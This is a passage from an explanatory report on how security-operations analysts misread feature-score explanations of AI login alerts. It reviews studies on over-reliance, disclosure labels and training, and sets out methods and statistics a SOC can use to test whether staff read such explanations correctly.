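Analysts who reach their own judgment before they see a recommendation can compare the two. Asking them to judge first is meant to keep them from accepting an alert just because its list of features looks convincing, but it doesn't teach them what a feature score means.

Earlier research on having people decide before seeing the AI's advice was encouraging. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which deciding first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though it also lowered trust in the system. In another study it cites, veterinary radiologists who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI. In a third, people and AI together performed better when people decided first.

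Spillner and colleagues found the opposite effect on over-reliance. They analysed answers from 298 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. About half saw the AI's prediction immediately. The rest gave their own answer first, then saw the prediction and made a final decision. Some participants in each group also saw the three features that best fitted the prediction. The AI was wrong about 4 of the 15 students.

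The odds of accepting the AI's wrong predictions were about 1.6 times as high for people who decided first. If the other group had accepted 40% of them, for example, those who decided first would have accepted about 51%. The explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance and didn't significantly change the effect of deciding first. Among people who decided first, those who saw explanations reported higher trust.

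Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. People who made the same mistake as the AI may also have taken its answer as confirmation and stopped thinking. In the car-price experiment by Matschak and colleagues, people also gave up right answers even when they had decided first.

The new result doesn't overturn the earlier ones, because it depends on only four wrong predictions and participants made imaginary decisions in an unfamiliar job. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the most helpful kind of AI support depends strongly on the task, and the best time to show advice may too. Still, a SOC shouldn't assume that deciding before seeing the advice is harmless.

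Having analysts decide before they see the AI's answer would also be hard to do properly in a SOC. Analysts usually see a case because a system has flagged it, so they already know part of the answer. The tool could hide the risk score and the list of features, but not the fact that it raised an alert. Deciding first also takes longer. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, it added an average of 2.6 minutes over 15 cases, or about 10 seconds per case. They suggest using it selectively, for example when the AI has low confidence. That would save time but leave out the cases in which the AI is wrong with high confidence.

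### Stating the limits on screen

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested a remedy for unsupported conclusions. They first interviewed nine people, who looked at explanations of a model's decision about a credit-card limit. The participants mostly understood what the explanations stated, but when an explanation lacked information they wanted, they often made a plausible assumption. For example, some judged a feature's importance from a curve that showed only how the prediction changes as the feature varies.

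More explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes, whether they came from a dashboard with several charts or an ordinary chatbot that picked a suitable chart for each question. A person who has misread one chart can read the next one correctly and still believe the conclusion they drew from the first. Vendors therefore can't rely on adding another panel whenever users complain about an explanation.

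Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that checks whether the current explanation can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says so, explains why, and provides an explanation that can. If an analyst asked whether the new country made the alert real, a similar chatbot could explain that a feature score describes only the model's calculation and point the analyst to the login records.

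They compared this chatbot with a baseline and with a label that disclosed what the explanation could and couldn't show. The 316 online participants saw explanations from the same credit task. With the chatbot, participants recognised 65.7% of unsupported conclusions, about 16 percentage points more than with the label and 37 more than with the baseline. The label therefore improved on the baseline by about 21 points, more than half of the chatbot's improvement, and it needs no language model or conversation.

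This experiment is the most relevant evidence that changing an explanation can reduce misreading, although the participants weren't security staff and it tested what they understood, not whether they accepted wrong decisions. A chatbot might increase over-reliance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested 306 people judging loan applications and found that a chatbot that explained the AI made people rely on the AI more, including when it was wrong. That chatbot had a different purpose, but its effect is a reason to try the label first.

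A label also won't help if the chart beside it is misleading. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), some participants complained that the changing scale of SHAP charts had misled them. The software drew a long bar for every feature even when all of them contributed little. On a security dashboard, a login with a top score of +0.02 could look as alarming as one with +0.37. Using the same scale for every alert would prevent this but make small contributions harder to see.

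### Teaching people to read the numbers

A short explanation from another person can clear up a specific confusion. In the same 2023 study, LIME users didn't understand why some features had the same range of values in cases from different classes. After the researchers told them that the ranges depend on how features interact, the users said they understood, though they may have said so out of politeness. It would also be impractical for researchers to explain this in person to every analyst.

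Training can cover common misreadings in advance. *Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes course exercises in which students explain what a SHAP value of −1.5 means and whether SHAP values can be probabilities. On the log-odds scale, −1.5 lowers a predicted risk of 50% to about 18%, but a predicted risk of 5% only to about 1%, so working through the question would show an analyst that the same SHAP value can change risk by different amounts. The exercise alone doesn't show that students remember the answer when they see a real alert.

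Some evidence suggests that careful training helps. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), people who spent longer on a tutorial tended to answer questions about an explanation tool more accurately, even with little machine learning experience. One returned to the tutorial's worked example while answering. But people who spend longer on a tutorial may also take more care with the questions, and access to a tutorial wasn't enough for many of the people Kaur and colleagues surveyed.

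*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) provides stronger evidence that tutorials can work, but for a different skill. Participants learned which patterns a model uses to tell genuine reviews from fake ones, then judged reviews themselves. They judged about 60% of the reviews correctly, which was better than without training. Which tutorial they had taken made little difference. The researchers suspected that participants couldn't remember all the patterns after a short tutorial, so they then tested giving people help during the task.

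Analysts may have the same trouble remembering what a feature score doesn't show. A SOC could teach staff once how the score is calculated, using an example from its own alerts, and repeat the most important limits on screen. The training would take staff away from the alert queue for perhaps an hour, and new staff would need it too.

### A label for the login

A label for the login with a risk score of 0.70 could read:

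> This login has a risk score of 0.70, and the tool raises an alert at 0.50. The score is not a probability. Of the last 109 logins that scored 0.50 or higher, 9 were attacks. Compared with last month's average score of 0.10, the absence of any login from this country in the past 30 days raised the score by 0.37, four failed attempts in the previous ten minutes raised it by 0.32, and the company-managed device lowered it by 0.08 (figures are rounded). These numbers describe the model's calculation, not what caused the login. Subtracting a feature's number does not give the score without that feature; the model has to be run again. The model has no data on the user's travel plans or on what happened after the login. The next step is to phone the user on the number in the staff directory.

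The first paragraph distinguishes the score from the chance of an attack and gives the analyst a reason to doubt even a convincing list. The second paragraph gives the average that the feature scores are measured against. The warning against subtraction would work best beside a button that reruns the model. Listing the information the model lacks should stop analysts from assuming that it covers everything. Rajhans likewise recommends telling analysts about a model's blind spots and about evidence against a threat. The last line directs the analyst to evidence outside the model.

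The label has more than 100 words, too many to read for every alert in a Tier 1 queue. The default view could show the label's first paragraph, the managed device as a fact in the user's favour, the model's blind spots and the next step. Analysts at any tier could then open the feature scores together with the warnings about them.

The count of real attacks is the hardest part to provide. A SOC has to record how its alerts turned out and start again whenever the vendor changes the model. Even then, 9 attacks in 109 alerts are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%. The count also depends on the analysts' judgement, because any attack they wrongly dismissed would appear as a false alarm.

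## How can an organisation test whether its staff read explanations correctly?

A SOC can ask its analysts what a list of feature scores means, and then check whether the list changes their decisions. It needs both tests because analysts can misread the list without making a wrong decision, and vice versa.

### Questions about a known alert

Analysts first see the login with a risk score of 0.70, the average of 0.10 and the three feature scores, laid out as on their own dashboard. They judge each statement as true, false or "the explanation does not say". Each of the six misreadings needs its own statement. Three of them could be:

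| Misreading | Statement | Correct answer | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | The +0.37 beside "new country" means that the model sees a 37% chance of an attack. | False | It is the country's share of the difference between this score and the average. |
| Removing a feature | If the model had not known the country, it would have given this login a score of 0.33. | The explanation does not say | Someone has to run the model again. (The result is 0.15.) |
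| Cause | Someone other than the user entered the password. | The explanation does not say | A thief and a forgetful employee can produce the same list. |

The other three statements could be "The new country is the strongest evidence of an attack", "Nobody has added a forwarding rule to the mailbox" and "A harmless login could have exactly this list". The explanation doesn't contain enough information to judge the first two, and the third is true.

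The test also needs statements that analysts can judge from the list, such as "The managed device lowered the risk score". Otherwise, someone who always chose "does not say" would score well without understanding the list. The SOC should score the two kinds of statement separately.

Xuan and colleagues tried out their questions on 12 researchers and then 15 online participants before the main experiment. A SOC could do the same with a few colleagues who won't take the test, and ask the model's developer to check the answers. The SOC could also ask analysts how confident they are in each answer, since a confident misreading is more worrying than a guess.

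These questions may make analysts more careful in the rest of the test. The SOC can reduce this effect by waiting a few weeks before the next part and withholding the answers until the end. It can also check for the effect by having half of the analysts take the two parts in the opposite order.

### Decisions on past alerts

Analysts then judge past alerts whose outcomes the SOC has established, including some that the system got wrong. Each analyst sees each alert once, in random order. Half of an analyst's alerts come with feature scores and half without, and a second group of analysts gets the reverse. Both versions show the risk score and the system's decision, so the feature scores are the only difference.

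Moosmann and colleagues checked the true cause of each alert against incident records and the asset database. They chose alerts recent enough that changes to the network hadn't altered the right answer, and they didn't tell the analysts how many were real.

A closed ticket is not enough to establish an outcome. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, notes that the assistant's reasoning influenced the analysts who used it, so they weren't independent judges of its accuracy. It suggests hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. For this test, those analysts should work without seeing the risk score or the feature list.

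If the system has made too few mistakes to test staff on, the SOC can plant some. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) did this with 167 security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono changed its verdict on some malicious emails to "not malicious" and attached a justification that suited a harmless email. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. For harmless emails shown to analysts as malicious, the two groups had about the same error rate (54% and 48%). A SOC should therefore count missed attacks and false alarms separately, because an average would hide this difference.

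Bono's comparison doesn't show how much harm the justifications did on their own, because the groups also differed in whether they saw the verdicts and in the order of the emails. Planting mistakes is also harder with feature scores, because the scores have to add up. The SOC would have to change the alert's inputs, run the model again and make the logs match.

The test software should record which logs and databases analysts open for each alert. If analysts open fewer of them when they have feature scores, and accept more wrong AI decisions as a result, the scores may be replacing their own checks.

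### A written reason for each decision

After each decision, the analyst writes down the probable cause of the alert and the evidence for it. This matters because Moosmann and colleagues found that analysts can make the right decision without being able to give the right reason.

Okazawa, Kanaoka and Yamamoto (2026) used more specific prompts in *A Usability Evaluation Method for SOC Tools Using a Simulated Operational Environment*. Their evaluators recorded how long an attack had lasted, whether it had succeeded and why they thought so, and why they escalated it. Prompts like these make answers easier to mark without suggesting a reason to the person answering.

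Two people who don't know whether the analyst saw the list of feature scores should compare each reason the analyst gave with the known cause. They can sort the reasons by whether they name the cause, name a wrong one, only repeat the list or the alert, or are too vague to judge. If more reasons repeat the list when analysts have it, the list has changed what they write but may not have helped them understand the alert.

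The markers also need to check how well they agree. Okazawa and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Their three evaluators discussed and revised their ratings until alpha passed 0.667, and finished at 0.729. A SOC should calculate alpha before any discussion, because afterwards it partly measures how well the markers persuaded each other.

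### Measuring two kinds of knowledge

The SOC can then compare the results of staff with more and less machine-learning knowledge, and do the same separately for security knowledge. Job titles and years of service are poor measures of either kind of knowledge. In Bono's trial, analysts with up to a year of experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than the others, probably because junior staff handle more reported phishing. Self-ratings aren't much better. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who rated their knowledge of the subject higher reported more trust in the AI, but they followed its advice about as often as the others.

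A few questions on each subject would be more informative. A machine learning question could be "A model flags 90% of attacks. Does it follow that 90% of its alerts are attacks?" (It doesn't.) A security question could describe 40 failed logins and ask which record would best distinguish a password-guessing attack from a backup program with an expired password. (The program's schedule would be a good answer.) Neither set should cover feature scores, because people who understand those would then, by definition, do well on both the knowledge test and the comprehension questions.

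Splitting 12 analysts into high and low on both kinds of knowledge would leave about three in each group. A single SOC can use the results to decide who needs which training, but it would have to pool its data with other SOCs to learn whether machine-learning knowledge generally makes people less likely to misread explanations.

### Why satisfaction and trust are not enough

An organisation cannot tell whether staff read explanations correctly by asking whether they find them clear and trust the system. Asking is much quicker than testing, and it can show whether staff are likely to use the tool. But in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, participants over-read the bar chart and the plot most, even though they rated these two explanations the easiest to understand.

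Trust ratings don't measure whether the system deserves trust, and people's stated trust only weakly predicts their behaviour (the correlation was 0.25 in the study by Spillner and colleagues).

Security staff don't necessarily prefer the tools they work best with. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, Rice and colleagues, 2022), 24 people, 21 of them from US Navy SOCs, investigated simulated incidents with and without six commercial tools that gather data and automate routine steps. The correlation between how much participants liked a tool and how well they performed with it was slightly negative. The tools also made investigations faster but may have made the written records less accurate or complete, so an organisation can't safely use speed as a measure of accuracy.

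Expert ratings can miss problems too. In their study, Okazawa and colleagues evaluated the monitoring software themselves, and all three gave it 4 out of 5 for letting users explain with valid reasoning why an alert needs action or can be ignored. They had time to study the software, but analysts with five minutes per alert may not manage such an explanation, even if the software makes it possible.

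### How many decisions are enough?

In the invented example of 100 alerts, analysts accepted 9 of the 20 wrong decisions without feature scores and 15 with them. The increase from 45% to 75% looks alarming, but 20 decisions are few. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible values for a percentage and works reasonably well for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

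Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of decisions, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The intervals are about 26–66% without feature scores and 53–89% with them. They overlap, which doesn't rule out a difference, but a 95% interval for the difference itself runs from just below zero to 54 percentage points, so feature scores may have had no effect or may have more than doubled over-reliance.

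**More cases** would narrow the range. If 12 analysts each judge all 20 wrong decisions, half with feature scores and half without, the SOC gets 120 answers in each condition. With the same percentages, and treating every answer as independent, the intervals become:

| Answers in each condition | Without feature scores | With feature scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26–66% | 53–89% |
| 120 | 36–54% | 67–82% |

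The SOC needs far more data to detect a smaller effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 75%, it needs about 41 independent answers in each condition. For a rise from 45% to 55%, it needs about 390 in each condition.

**Paired comparisons** can get more out of the same number of answers, because some alerts are harder than others. The SOC could give each of the 20 wrong decisions to two analysts with similar knowledge, one of whom sees the feature scores. McNemar's test then uses only the alerts on which the two disagree. The totals of 9 and 15 could come from very different pairs:

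| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Both analysts accept | 9 | 5 |
| Only the analyst with feature scores accepts | 6 | 10 |
| Only the analyst without feature scores accepts | 0 | 4 |
| Neither accepts | 5 | 1 |
| Exact p-value | 0.03 | 0.18 |

In example A, every disagreement points the same way, which would rarely happen by chance. The evidence in example B is much weaker. With so few disagreements, the SOC should use the exact version of the test. Moosmann and colleagues compared two of their alerts, which 12 and 9 of the 12 analysts had judged correctly. They reported that an imbalance at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the alerts were equally difficult. That figure matches the approximate version of the test, but the exact version gives 25%, because only three analysts had different results on the two alerts.

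**A model that allows for repeated answers** deals with another problem. The 120 answers in each condition come from only 12 people, and an analyst who trusts the system will tend to accept many of its mistakes. If answers by the same person have a correlation of just 0.1, the 120 answers say about as much about the rate of over-reliance as 63 independent ones. Spillner and colleagues used a *mixed-effects logistic regression*, which gives each person and each case its own starting level. For this test, it could look like this:

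$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept}_{ij})}{1 - P(\text{accept}_{ij})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_{ij} + a_i + c_j$$

$E_{ij}$ is 1 if analyst $i$ saw feature scores for alert $j$ and 0 otherwise, $a_i$ is that analyst's general tendency to accept wrong decisions, and $c_j$ is how tempting the alert's wrong decision is. The SOC wants to know $\beta_1$, the effect of the feature scores. Since every analyst works both with and without the scores, a generally trusting analyst doesn't distort the comparison much. A fuller model would also let the effect of the scores vary between analysts. No model can make up for testing very few people, and results from 12 analysts in one SOC might not hold in another.

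### Limits in practice

A shortage of confirmed outcomes will probably limit the test most. Attacks are rare, and a SOC may never learn that it dismissed one. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to create cases with known answers. Its software combines recorded pieces of attack traffic into complete attacks and injects them into a SOC's live data or into a separate copy of its network. The idea comes from LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, which injects artificial signals to check that it would detect real ones. In a trial with 124 students as analysts, the method detected the effect of a worse SOC configuration and showed no differences where there should have been none.

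Rosso and colleagues measured how well people found attacks, not how they read explanations. To test the latter by injecting artificial attacks, a SOC would first have to run the attacks through its model and keep those that the model wrongly scores as harmless. It would then have to place them in the queue with that verdict, since analysts may otherwise never see them.

Injection also helps when staff behave differently because they know they are being tested. Analysts may check more carefully in a scheduled exercise than at the end of a night shift, but they don't know when an injected attack will arrive or what it will look like. The SOC should still tell them in advance that such tests take place, promise not to use individual results in performance reviews, and have someone ready to stop analysts from shutting down a real server.

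The hardest problem to avoid is an unrealistically high rate of mistakes in the test. If a system is wrong about 2% of alerts, each analyst would have to judge 1,000 alerts to see 20 mistakes, which would take more than 80 hours at five minutes per alert. Including 20 mistakes in a set of 100 alerts would cut the test to just over eight hours, but the system would be wrong 20% of the time. With 40 alerts, the test would take a little over three hours, but half of the system's decisions would be wrong. Analysts who notice so many mistakes may become suspicious and catch more than they would at work, so the test could make over-reliance look less common than it is.

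Bono told the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts how often those verdicts were right, using figures that matched the trial. This prevents surprises, but a SOC that did the same would be testing how its staff treat a less accurate system than their own. The alternative is to hide the mistakes in ordinary work. At one mistake a week, each shown to a single analyst, collecting 20 decisions with feature scores and 20 without would take about nine months, and the vendor might change the model before then.
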